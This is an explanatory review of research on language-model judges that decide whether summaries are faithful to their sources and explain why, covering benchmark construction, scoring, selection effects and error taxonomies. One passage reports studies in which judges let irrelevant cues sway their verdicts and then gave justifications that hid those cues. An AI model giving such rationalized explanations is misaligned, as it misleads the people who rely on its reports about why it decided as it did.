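# Wrong explanations in language-model judgements of summary faithfulness

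## Judging a summary against its source and explaining the judgement

Language models now write many of the summaries that people read, and developers use other language models to check them. The checking model compares a summary with its source and decides whether the source supports everything in the summary. Often it also explains its decision in a sentence or two. The explanation can be wrong even when the decision is right, and researchers have seen this often enough to study it as a separate problem.

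*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) includes a short text about the Apollo 11 mission. In the text, Neil Armstrong is 38 and Buzz Aldrin is 39. The mission launches on July 16, 1969, and both men land on the Moon four days later, with Armstrong the first to walk on it. The accompanying summary wrongly gives Armstrong's age as 39 and the landing date as July 16. Suppose a language model is asked whether the summary is faithful, and it answers no and gives this reason, invented for illustration: "The summary has Aldrin landing on the Moon, but according to the source only Armstrong did." The model is right that the summary is unfaithful, but its reason is wrong because the source has both men landing. An editor who trusted that reason would remove a correct statement about Aldrin and leave both real errors in place.

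The text about the mission is the *source*, the document that the summary should condense. The language model is the *judge*. Its decision that the summary is consistent or inconsistent with the source is the *verdict*, and the text it generates to justify the verdict is the *explanation*, which other writers call a rationale, a justification or a critique.

The judge has to assess *summary faithfulness*, which many papers call factual consistency. A summary is faithful if the source states or implies every statement in it. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) applies this test sentence by sentence to summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, and counts a whole summary as inconsistent if one sentence fails. A summary that dated the Moon landing to July 20 would be faithful even if the source never gave that date, because it follows from July 16 and "four days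 later" in the source.

Faithfulness to a source is separate from truth about the world. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that called water odorless would be true but unfaithful to the passage. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026), in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, make the same distinction and label summaries only against the input document. In practice the distinction is not quite strict. Tang and colleagues let a summary add common knowledge without penalty, and Bao and colleagues keep a separate label, "benign", for unsupported additions that a reader would accept or even welcome.

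### What goes in and what comes out

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024), a benchmark of summaries with planted errors, uses two prompts that show the standard forms of the task.

The "detect and explain" prompt hands the judge a document and a summary that may or may not be consistent with it. The judge must reply in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read, with two fields. One holds the verdict, yes or no. The other holds the explanation if the verdict is no, and stays empty if it is yes. For the Apollo summary, the flawed answer above would come out like this:

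```
{"consistent": "no",
 "explanation": "The summary has Aldrin landing on the Moon, but according to the source only Armstrong did."}
```

The judge produces an explanation only when it reports an error, so there is no explanation to examine for an error it misses. When it reports an error in a faithful summary, its explanation must be wrong because there is no error to identify.

The "explain error given detection" prompt tells the judge that the summary contains a factual error and asks for one or two sentences identifying the inconsistent fact. The reply has a single field, the explanation. Because the prompt supplies the verdict, the judge no longer has to detect an error before explaining it. However, the judge also cannot answer that nothing is wrong, so a model that finds no error in the Apollo summary must still name one, and may well choose Aldrin.

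Under "detect and explain" the verdict also comes first. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so it has already written the word "no" when it begins the explanation. Tang and colleagues used a similar format, where the judge starts with "Yes." or "No." and then gives its reason within 50 words. In a small trial they asked for the explanation before the answer instead, but performance did not change. The judges still tended to declare the sentence consistent or inconsistent first and then explain. A chain-of-thought prompt is a stronger way to reverse the order, because it has the model reason step by step before it answers. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used prompts of this kind and asked for a list of the inconsistencies only at the end.

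### The errors a judge has to find

A careful reader immediately spots summary errors that flatly contradict the source, but many errors are harder to see. Tang and colleagues developed a list of error types with professional linguists, and the five in the table account for much of this difficulty.

| Error | In the summary | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic information: content that the source does not contain | President Obama has called for reforms in procurement | No mention of Obama calling for them |
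| A property given to the wrong entity | The current fleet is over budget and overdue | The fleet meant to replace it is over budget and overdue |
| Wrong inference | Three carmakers plan to cut 300,000 jobs between them | Cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which make 100,000 |
| Opinion stated as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | A travel expert offers this as his view |
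| Shift of meaning | A trial will begin on Monday | The trial will resume on Monday |

Their list also includes outright contradictions and errors of tense or certainty, as when the source says a ruling *could* let students graduate and the summary says it *has* let them.

Both errors in the Apollo summary give a property to the wrong entity. The source gives 39 as Aldrin's age and July 16 as the launch date. Such errors are hard for a judge to catch because every word of the faulty statement has a match somewhere in the source, and only the connection between them is wrong. Extrinsic information poses a different difficulty because it may be true. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the source reports a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid but doesn't name the asteroid, and the summary correctly names it as Ryugu. A judge that has learned the name elsewhere may fail to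 flag it as missing from the source.

Researchers do not fully agree on how to classify shifts of meaning. Tang and colleagues count them as factual inconsistencies. Tanaka and colleagues treat a misleading paraphrase as unfaithful but do not call it a hallucination, the usual word for content that the input contradicts or fails to support. In one of their examples, the source only suggests that Pakistan might lose its preferential treatment from the United States, but the summary describes someone warning of it. A judge that accepts this summary makes a mistake under Tang and colleagues' scheme, but not under Tanaka and colleagues' scheme if the question is only about hallucination.

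Summary faithfulness concerns what a summary states, so an omission is not a faithfulness error. A summary that leaves out the most important fact in its source may be poor, but it can still be faithful.

### Faithful summaries, correct explanations and faithful explanations

The word "faithful" has two uses in this literature. A faithful *summary* agrees with its source, while a faithful *explanation* describes what actually produced the judge's verdict. Most benchmarks measure a third property, whether an explanation is *correct*, meaning that it identifies a real error in the summary and accurately describes how the summary departs from the source.

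A person can check whether an explanation is correct by comparing it with the source and the summary. The annotators for *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) did this. Under their guidelines, an explanation was entirely correct if it identified and explained at least one inconsistency in the summary. An explanation of the Apollo summary that mentioned only Armstrong's age would therefore count as entirely correct, even though it overlooks the landing date.

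An explanation can be correct even if it played no part in the verdict. Suppose the Apollo summary comes with a note saying that an unreliable program wrote it. The judge answers "inconsistent" because of the note, and would have answered "consistent" without it. When asked for a reason afterwards, the judge finds the ages in the text and writes that Armstrong was 38. This explanation is true, but it omits the note that caused the verdict.

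The Apollo case is imaginary, but judges behave this way in related tasks. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models comparing two answers favoured the one labelled 2025 over the one labelled 1950, and their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely acknowledge such cues, even when their verdicts change sharply. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call explanations "rationalized" when they persuade a human reader but cite features that did not cause the decision.

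The reverse happens when a judge reports its real reason, but that reason is bad. Peisakhovsky and colleagues describe a summary of the asteroid mission that is consistent with its source but omits that the mission was hailed as a major achievement. A model listed this omission as a factual inconsistency. If the omission really was the reason for the model's judgement, the explanation is faithful but incorrect, because an omission is not a factual error. Such an explanation is still useful because it shows that the judge has misunderstood its task.

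A reader can tell that the invented explanation about Aldrin is incorrect but not whether it is faithful, because the wording would be the same either way. The judge may have treated "first man" as "only man" and based its verdict on that. Or the wrong age may have led to the verdict, and the judge may have added the sentence about Aldrin afterwards because it was plausible.

Before language models were common as judges, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches the model's reasoning, from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people. They argued that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also advised against testing faithfulness with human-provided right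 answers, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision should be mistaken too. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as changing the input and checking whether the verdict and explanation change together. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation is completely faithful, and preferred to assess how faithful it is for a given task or kind of input.

### Why anyone asks for an explanation

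The most practical reason to explain a verdict is to locate the error. A verdict alone doesn't distinguish a summary with one error from a summary with five, or show where the errors are. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found more than one inconsistency in roughly 45% of the summaries in their benchmark. They also argue that free text locates errors better than the older methods of marking phrases or splitting a summary into small claims. In the source text of their example, police investigate the company Philips after strong sales on Amazon and let it continue trading. In the summary, police order Amazon to cease operations. Marking that claim as false doesn't show whether the error is in the company, the police or the order. A one-sentence explanation can specify that the company was Philips and that it could continue trading.

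Explanations also help people who check summaries by hand, a use that predates the current judges. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes FactCCX, a model that highlighted relevant passages in the article and the summary. Crowd workers found the highlights helpful, though the paper notes that the highlights may also have biased them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques in ordinary language. The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had inserted to mislead.

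Asking human annotators to explain their judgements is useful too. In Tang and colleagues' study, agreement between pairs of annotators was only 0.42 on the interviews and 0.34 on the council meetings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' written reasons showed that some had wrongly marked sentences as inconsistent because the summary was incomplete or off topic, which are not faithfulness errors. The researchers could then remove these false labels, which would have been hard to identify from yes-or-no answers alone.

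Finally, explanations serve to justify evaluations that no person carries out. Thorat and colleagues built their benchmark partly because earlier ones lacked good explanations for testing whether a model can justify what it detects. An editor repairing the Apollo summary needs a correct explanation, however the judge arrived at it. But someone deciding whether to use the same judge on ten thousand summaries also needs to know how it got there. A judge that reacted to an attached note and only then noticed the ages has given a correct explanation this time, but it may well pass the next faulty summary with a flattering note.

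## How explanations are scored and how often they are correct

Checking whether an explanation is correct requires knowing what is wrong with the summary. Even professional annotators often disagree about that, so many researchers insert the errors themselves. They take a summary they know to be faithful, change a phrase so that it no longer agrees with the source, and describe the error. They can then compare a judge's explanation with this description. SummExecEdit, the benchmark from Thorat and colleagues, uses this method to test 22 language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

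### Planting one error in a faithful summary

The summaries come from SummEdits, an older benchmark introduced in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*. It covers ten kinds of text, including news, podcasts, US bills, scenes from Shakespeare and sales calls. Annotators read each source with its summary and threw out the pair if the summary was badly written or contained any inconsistency, which left only 58% of the pairs.

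Thorat and colleagues gave these sources and verified summaries to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and asked each model for six edits per pair. An edit has three parts: a phrase copied exactly from the summary, a replacement for it, and one or two sentences on why the replacement is an error. For a faithful summary of the Apollo 11 text, an edit might look like this (the example is invented):

```
{"original_text": "were part of the Apollo 11 mission",
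 "replace_text": "led the Apollo 11 mission",
 "explanation": "The document says Armstrong and Aldrin were part of the mission, but the summary says they led it."}
```

A program then swaps the two phrases, which is why the paper calls the edits "executable". The rest of the summary stays the same. The benchmark stores the last field as the *reference explanation*. The model that writes this explanation has a large advantage over any judge because it also wrote the edit.

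Thorat and colleagues compared executable edits with having a model rewrite the whole summary to include an error. They tried both methods on about 100 pairs and checked by hand whether each edit or rewrite changed a single element, made the summary inconsistent, was not trivial, and came with a good explanation. With Claude 3 Opus, 49% of the executable edits and 30% of the rewrites met all four conditions. With GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 44% and 21%.

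The prompt forbids easy errors such as negations, antonyms and random changes to names, dates or numbers. Models do not always follow these instructions, so GPT-4 Turbo then classified every edit as a date change, number change, antonym change or "other", and Thorat and colleagues kept only "other". This filter would have removed both errors in the Apollo summary from the previous section, a wrong number and a wrong date. This left 2,121 inconsistent summaries. They added 2,120 consistent ones from SummEdits, in which the edits had changed the wording but not the facts, for a total of 4,241.

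The method produces a known error only if the edit makes the summary inconsistent. In the trial, 6% to 8% of the otherwise well-controlled executable edits from the two chosen models did not do so, according to at least one annotator. The quality control that the paper describes for the full benchmark is the filter for trivial edits, which does not test whether an edit made the summary inconsistent. If the rate stayed the same, well over 100 of the 2,121 "inconsistent" summaries would be faithful, and a judge that correctly accepted them would lose points.

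### Detection, explanation and joint scores

Under the "detect and explain" prompt, the *detection score* is the share of the 2,121 inconsistent summaries that the judge flags. Each explanation is graded 1 if it is entirely correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *explanation score* is the average grade over the summaries that the judge flagged. The *joint score* is the average grade over all 2,121 summaries, counting each one that the judge did not flag as 0.

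Let N be the number of inconsistent summaries, F the number that the judge flags, and G the sum of the grades for its explanations. Then:

```
detection score   = F / N
explanation score = G / F
joint score       = G / N = detection score × explanation score
```

Claude 3 Opus has a detection score of 0.67, so it flagged about 1,421 of the 2,121 summaries. Its explanation score is 0.733, so the grades for those 1,421 explanations add up to about 1,042. Dividing 1,042 by 2,121 gives a joint score of 0.49, the highest of any model. Opus fell about 1,079 points short of a perfect result, losing 700 points on missed errors and 379 on explanations that were wrong or partly wrong. GPT-4o lost similar amounts on missed errors (583 points) and explanations (571 points).

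Because explanations can get partial credit, the explanation score alone doesn't show how many were entirely correct. A score of 0.733 could mean that 73% were entirely correct and the rest wrong, or that 47% were entirely correct and the rest partly correct.

The table gives scores for some of the judges. The fifth column comes from the "explain error given detection" prompt. The last column is calculated from each judge's detection score and its overall accuracy on the 4,241 summaries.

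| Judge | Detection | Explanation, flagged summaries only | Joint | Explanation, when told of an error | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.67 | 0.733 | 0.491 | 0.684 | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.728 | 0.665 | 0.484 | 0.628 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.725 | 0.629 | 0.456 | 0.684 | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.581 | 0.714 | 0.415 | 0.711 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.431 | 0.893 | 0.386 | 0.651 | 5% |
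| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.537 | 0.686 | 0.369 | 0.706 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.872 | 0.309 | 0.270 | 0.478 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.107 | 0.735 | 0.079 | 0.488 | 2% |

Claude 3 Opus may have had an advantage because it wrote some of the edits. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* warns that a benchmark can favour models similar to the one that made its edits. However, GPT-4 Turbo had the same possible advantage and came only fourth.

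A more serious problem is that none of the three scores counts false alarms. A judge that called every summary inconsistent would have a perfect detection score, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to doing that. The benchmark never grades the explanations that come with false alarms, all of which are wrong. If each of them got a zero, and half the summaries in the collection were faithful, the average grade over all of a judge's alarms would be about 0.80 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.53 for Claude 3 Opus. Opus has the better joint score because it finds more errors, but an editor who checks only the flagged summaries would find Gemini's explanations right much more often.

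### Why a cautious judge looks good

Mistral-7B has a slightly higher explanation score than Claude 3 Opus, 0.735 against 0.733. Mistral-7B is a far weaker model, but its score covers only the roughly 227 summaries that it flagged. When the prompt stated that every summary contained an error, it had to explain all 2,121, and its score fell to 0.488. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score also fell, from 0.893 on the 43% of errors that it flagged to 0.651 on the full set.

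This is a selection effect. Errors that are easy to notice are probably also easy to explain, so a judge that flags only obvious errors is scored on the easy cases. A judge that flags nearly everything, like Llama 3.1 8B, has to explain many errors that it hasn't really identified. Every model in the study accepted the same 60 inconsistent summaries, so the errors in those summaries were never explained. Most of them contained ungrounded information, a wrong inference or a subtle shift of meaning.

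Two of the differences that Thorat and colleagues report between models' explanations shrink when both models explain the same errors. They write that GPT-4o detects errors better than GPT-4 Turbo but explains them worse. When each model was scored on the summaries it flagged, the gap in explanation score was 0.085, but GPT-4o flagged many more summaries. The gap fell to 0.027 when both had to explain all 2,121 errors. Thorat and colleagues also find that explanations improved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash while detection got worse. The newer model's lead in explanation score shrinks from 0.26 to 0.03 when both explain the same set. Most of the apparent improvement may come from the newer model flagging fewer summaries.

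The "told of an error" score is therefore better for comparing how well models explain errors. However, nine of the 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better on the full set than on the errors they chose to flag, which should not happen if selection were the only difference between the two prompts. The second prompt also asks for only one or two sentences, which leaves less room for irrelevant additions that make a correct explanation only partly correct. This could explain the higher scores, but the paper does not test it.

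The two scores together also allow an estimate of how well a judge explains the errors it missed. If Gemini 2.0 Flash explains the errors it flagged equally well under both prompts, it must average about 0.47 on the errors it missed to reach 0.651 overall. The same calculation gives 0.46 for Mistral-7B. So these models can often find an error they missed at first, once they are told that there is one. The estimates are rough because the prompts differ, but they suggest that a low detection score is partly due to a bias against answering "inconsistent".

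### Letting a language model grade the explanations

Grading 22 models on thousands of summaries by hand would take too long, so Thorat and colleagues used a language model as the grader. To choose a method, two of them first graded about 1,200 explanations by hand. Both graded 300 of these, and their grades on that shared set had a correlation of 0.885, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The team then tried four models as graders, each with four prompts. Every prompt includes the explanation, but the prompts differ in what else they include. The table gives the correlation with the human grades.

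| Grader | Source and edited summary | Original and edited summary | Both summaries and reference explanation | Reference explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.603 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.801 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.076 | 0.478 | 0.732 | 0.725 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.103 | 0.118 | 0.325 | 0.563 |

A grader given only the source and the edited summary has to find the error before it can tell whether the explanation is right. The judges are being tested on this same task, and GPT-4o missed more than a quarter of these errors as a judge. The weaker graders were almost useless in this setting. Adding the original summary helps because the grader can compare it with the edited one to find the changed phrase. A reference explanation makes the task easier still, since the grader only has to decide whether two short texts describe the same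 error.

Thorat and colleagues conclude that the reference explanation alone works best, and they used it with GPT-4o to produce the benchmark's scores. Their results support this conclusion only for the two OpenAI graders. Both Claude models did slightly better when they also saw the two summaries. For a strong grader, the choice of prompt hardly matters as long as it includes either the original summary or the reference.

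Two papers from 2026 are consistent with this, although neither grades explanations of summary errors. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ratings from 12 people with ratings from six language models. The two groups agreed only weakly on SummEval, a collection of summaries with quality ratings, and the paper notes that such items are hard to score without more context or a reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash graded short answers to questions, and two annotators checked 400 of them against reference answers. The model's agreement with the annotators was 0.97 and 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.95. Short answers are easier to match than explanations, because there is often only one way to write the answer to a mathematics problem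 but many ways to say that two astronauts did not lead a mission.

Newer models still seem to need a reference. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why a rule system had denied a request, such as an application for public housing. Three graders, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, saw the case and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. Some of these high ratings were deserved, because 74% to 97% of the explanations, depending on the model that wrote them, cited a rule that had led to the denial. But the ratings barely distinguished these explanations from the rest. A grader rated an explanation that cited a true reason above one that did not only 54% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, while guessing would achieve 50%.

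The same graders could do much better on a different question. Many of the requests broke several rules, so an applicant could fix the problem named in the explanation and still be turned down. When Arunkumar asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna separated useful explanations from useless ones 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92%, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. The equivalent question for a summary is whether it becomes faithful once an editor corrects what the explanation identifies as wrong. An explanation that mentions only Armstrong's age would fail this test because the wrong landing date would remain.

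### What a reference explanation can get wrong

A grader that sees only a reference explanation cannot give credit for a real error that the reference leaves out. Suppose the reference for the Apollo summary mentions only Armstrong's age, and the judge correctly identifies an error in the landing date. The judge's explanation scores zero because it doesn't match the reference. A grader with access to the source could accept it.

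How much this matters depends on how many unlisted errors there are. SummExecEdit should have few, because annotators checked each summary before a model inserted a single error. For TofuEval, where the errors arose naturally, Tang and colleagues found that when two annotators both marked the same sentence as inconsistent, their written explanations meant the same thing over 95% of the time. But TofuEval works on single sentences, which have less room for a second error than whole summaries do.

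Other benchmarks contain many unlabelled errors. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* examined AggreFact, a collection of news summaries with human labels. GPT-4 judged 101 summaries inconsistent that were labelled consistent. An annotator read its explanations and found that 80 correctly described a real error, at least in part. A grader that relied on the labels would have marked GPT-4 down for mistakes in the labels.

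In SummExecEdit there is also a sign that the automatic grades are too low. Besides the automatic scores for all 22 models, Thorat and colleagues report scores from a human annotator for 14 of them:

| Judge | Human score, flagged summaries | Automatic | Human score, told of an error | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.897 (29 explanations) | 0.733 | 0.884 (39) | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.821 (28) | 0.629 | 0.884 (39) | 0.684 |
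| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.807 (26) | 0.714 | 0.800 (20) | 0.711 |

With only 29 explanations, a score of 0.897 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction, so the human scores are too imprecise to show which of these models explains errors best. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap between human and automatic scores, because the human score is higher for all 14 models under both prompts. This gap is compatible with the high correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the human ones, because correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together, and taking 0.15 off every grade wouldn't change that.

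The paper does not explain the difference. The automatic grader may reject explanations that describe the planted error in unexpected terms or that identify a different real error. The annotator, who was one of the researchers, may also have been lenient. If the human score is more accurate, the joint score for Claude 3 Opus would be about 0.60 instead of 0.49. The automatic scores are still useful for comparing models, but I would not read them as the share of explanations that a careful person would accept.

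### Two counts by hand

The largest hand-graded collection comes from an older paper, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, for which annotators read more than 3,600 explanations from 16 models dating from 2023 or earlier. Each summary was a single sentence from a news article with one simple error planted in it: a wrong date, name, number or pronoun, or an added negation. In one example, the source reports that the television judge Mary Berry is leaving a show because of "loyalty" to the BBC, and the summary calls her "he". GPT-4's explanation correctly identified the pronoun as an error. Claude 1.3's did too, but it also listed the true statement about loyalty as an error, so it was only partly correct.

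Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave entirely correct explanations more than half the time. Nine of the 16 models did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than Claude 1.3 at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, but gave only about half as many correct explanations.

The annotators also recorded how the other explanations failed. MPT-7B-Chat and OpenAI's Davinci-003 gave correct explanations about equally often, 21% and 24% of the time. When Davinci-003 failed, it often gave no explanation. MPT-7B-Chat was more likely to give a plausible explanation with faulty reasoning, which can mislead a reader.

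Tang and colleagues ran a much smaller test on TofuEval, whose errors arose naturally in summaries written by language models. Three of the researchers judged whether 20 explanations from each of six models agreed with a human annotator's explanations. GPT-4 was correct in 80% of cases. The others ranged from 40% for Vicuna-33B to 60% for WizardLM-13B, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 50%. With so few explanations, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the sample is too small to rank the other five models reliably.

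Both studies graded explanations only where the judge had correctly flagged a summary or sentence as inconsistent, so both have the selection effect. GPT-4's 80% is its success rate in explaining errors it had already noticed. That figure excludes the errors GPT-4 missed and the reasons it gave for objecting to faithful sentences.

### Matching whole lists of errors

A summary with several errors needs a different kind of score, so Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL. They drew 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent and 500 labelled consistent from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with news summaries.

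Some of the existing explanations ran several errors together, some were vague, and a few were wrong. The researchers could use only a quarter of them unchanged as references, and rewrote the others as lists with one error per item. They also dropped summaries that had almost nothing to do with their sources. Then they had a language model suggest further errors, with instructions to include anything doubtful, and checked each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. The researchers found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent. They removed 181 summaries on which they could not decide, leaving 1,405, of which 1,121 were inconsistent.

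In FINAL, a judge must list every inconsistency in a summary. GPT-4o then receives the summary, the judge's list and the reference list, and pairs the items that describe the same error. *Precision* is the share of the judge's items that match a reference error, and *recall* is the share of reference errors that the judge found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

The Apollo summary has two reference errors, Armstrong's age and the landing date. If a judge lists the age, Aldrin's presence on the Moon and the failure to mention that Armstrong was first, only the age matches a reference error. Precision is then 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The grading rules of *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* would count the same answer as partly correct. FINAL lowers the judge's score both for missing the date and for the two complaints it should not have made.

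The pairing is fairly reliable. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had people do the same pairing for 140 summaries. GPT-4o found 92% of the human pairs, and 95% of the pairs it made agreed with the human ones.

The best judge was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B all scored below 0.60. Claude's precision was 0.66 and its recall 0.67, so about a third of its descriptions matched no known error and it missed about a third of the errors. Some of the wrong descriptions were objections to faithful summaries. When the researchers used the correct labels to remove faithful summaries beforehand, Claude's precision rose to 0.75 and its F1 to 0.71. A quarter of its descriptions were still wrong, even though every remaining summary contained at least one real error.

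FINAL also makes the selection effect easy to see, because it reports both precision and recall. With a plain prompt that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.78, higher than in its best run, but a recall of only 0.26. Grading only the errors it reported would favor this version, even though it missed about three quarters of all the errors.

### Newer models

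As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on SummExecEdit or FINAL, or on the correctness of explanations in TofuEval. Current models are much more capable than those tested in these studies and may well explain errors better.

The nearest recent results are in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model to give both a verdict and an explanation and compared it with larger models. Verdicts have clearly improved. On TofuEval's interviews, GPT-5.2 scored 85.4 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 71.5. On the council meetings, GPT-5.2 scored 79.8 and GPT-4o scored 76.9.

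Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.4 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 84.1. These ratings are not comparable with the explanation scores in SummExecEdit, because they cover only cases where the verdict was right and none of the three qualities requires the explanation to match a known error. An explanation that wrongly said, clearly and in detail, that Aldrin never landed on the Moon could score well on readability, and perhaps on the other two.

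## The kinds of wrong explanation

GPT-4o's explanation score of 0.629 on SummExecEdit shows that many of its explanations failed in some way, but not how they failed. A judge loses half a point for adding either a harmless aside or a false accusation to a correct explanation. Three research teams have read wrong explanations one by one and sorted them into kinds. Their categories differ, so the same explanation can get quite different labels.

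### Five answers about one pronoun

The oldest scheme, from *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, labels each answer as a whole. The paper used 150 summaries, 25 of them faithful and 25 with each of five kinds of planted error. Two professional annotators labelled the models' explanations for the faulty sentences, in shuffled order and without knowing which model had written each one. If a length limit had cut an explanation off, they ignored the unfinished sentence.

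One of the faulty sentences calls Mary Berry "he". The rest of the sentence, that she will not follow her baking show to Channel 4 out of "loyalty" to the BBC, is correct. The table gives a shortened version of a real answer for each label.

| Label | Definition | Answer about Berry |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | Identifies and explains a real error | GPT-4: the summary calls Berry "he" instead of "she" |
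| Partly correct | Identifies a real error, but adds something wrong or beside the point | Claude 1.3: the summary is wrong to call Berry "he" and wrong to state that she cited loyalty |
| No explanation | Gives only a verdict | Babbage-001: "No" |
| Unrelated | Concerns something other than factual consistency, or is not an explanation at all | LLaMA-13B: "No", then a sentence from the article about the show's move to Channel 4 |
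| Incorrect | Does not correctly identify an error in the summary | Alpaca-13B: the article does not mention Berry announcing that she would leave |

The researchers collected more than one label for about 200 explanations. The annotators' agreement on these explanations was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

"Incorrect" is the least informative of the five labels because it doesn't describe what is wrong with the explanation. Alpaca's answer is false, since the article reports the announcement. The label also doesn't show that the answer uses "she" where the summary has "he", which corrects the summary's one real error while disputing a true statement.

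### What an explanation blames and why its claim is false

Thorat and colleagues examined 350 explanations that they had graded as wrong or partly correct. Each explanation was about a summary with a single planted error, and they looked at how the explanation related to that error.

| Fault | What the explanation does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Blames a part of the summary or source that has nothing to do with the error | 45.4% |
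| Unrelated additions | Explains the error correctly, then continues with something irrelevant | 28.9% |
| Omission confusion | Objects to details that the summary leaves out | 15.4% |
| Vagueness | Is hard to understand or leaves out too much to explain the error | 10.3% |

Some of these explanations would still show an editor where the error is. Those with unrelated additions contain the correct explanation, and a vague one may also point to the right error. Between 29% and 39% of the 350 explanations therefore identify the planted error, although none earned full marks.

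Because a judge in FINAL lists each inconsistency separately, Peisakhovsky and colleagues could study single claims instead of whole explanations. They drew 100 false alarms at random from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They checked by hand that the automatic grader had correctly rejected each claim, then worked out why the claim was false.

The examples all concern one short text about an asteroid mission. The text first mentions "a Japanese spacecraft" that landed on an asteroid, and then "the Hayabusa2 probe", which touched down and later returned samples to Earth. The summary reports the same events, but calls the craft Japan's "Hayabusa2 spacecraft" and says it "has returned" the samples. The summary is faithful, so every objection to it is a false alarm.

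| Kind of false alarm | The judge's claim | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The text never claims that the samples returned to Earth | The text states this directly |
| Missed deduction | The text does not state that Hayabusa2 is Japanese | The probe and the Japanese spacecraft are clearly the same craft |
| Omission | The summary fails to mention that the mission was a major achievement | A faithful summary can leave this out |
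| Overly literal reading | The summary has "spacecraft" where the text has "probe" | Both words fit |
| Invented content | The summary implies that the landing was recent | "Has returned" does not imply this |

Missed deductions and omissions were the most common kinds of wrong explanation, but the boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. For example, the judge that read "has returned" as a sign of a recent landing may have taken the tense too literally, and another researcher could reasonably have classified the claim that way.

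It is unknown how closely two people would agree on these finer categories. Thorat and colleagues report an agreement of 0.81 on the grades of correct, partly correct and wrong, but none on the four faults. Peisakhovsky and colleagues report 0.73 on which extra errors to add to the benchmark. Only the five labels from *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* come with a measure of how reliably people can apply them.

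The four faulty answers about Berry show how the schemes relate. Neither of the later teams classified these answers, so the labels in the last two columns are based on those teams' definitions.

| Answer | *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* | Thorat and colleagues | Peisakhovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3: the pronoun and the loyalty are both wrong | Partly correct | Unrelated additions | One correct item and one false alarm (overlooked information) |
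| Babbage-001: "No" | No explanation | No category | Nothing to classify, and the error counts as missed |
| LLaMA-13B: a sentence about the move to Channel 4 | Unrelated | Misattribution or omission confusion | Omission, if it is a claim about the summary at all |
| Alpaca-13B: no announcement in the article | Incorrect | Misattribution | Overlooked information |

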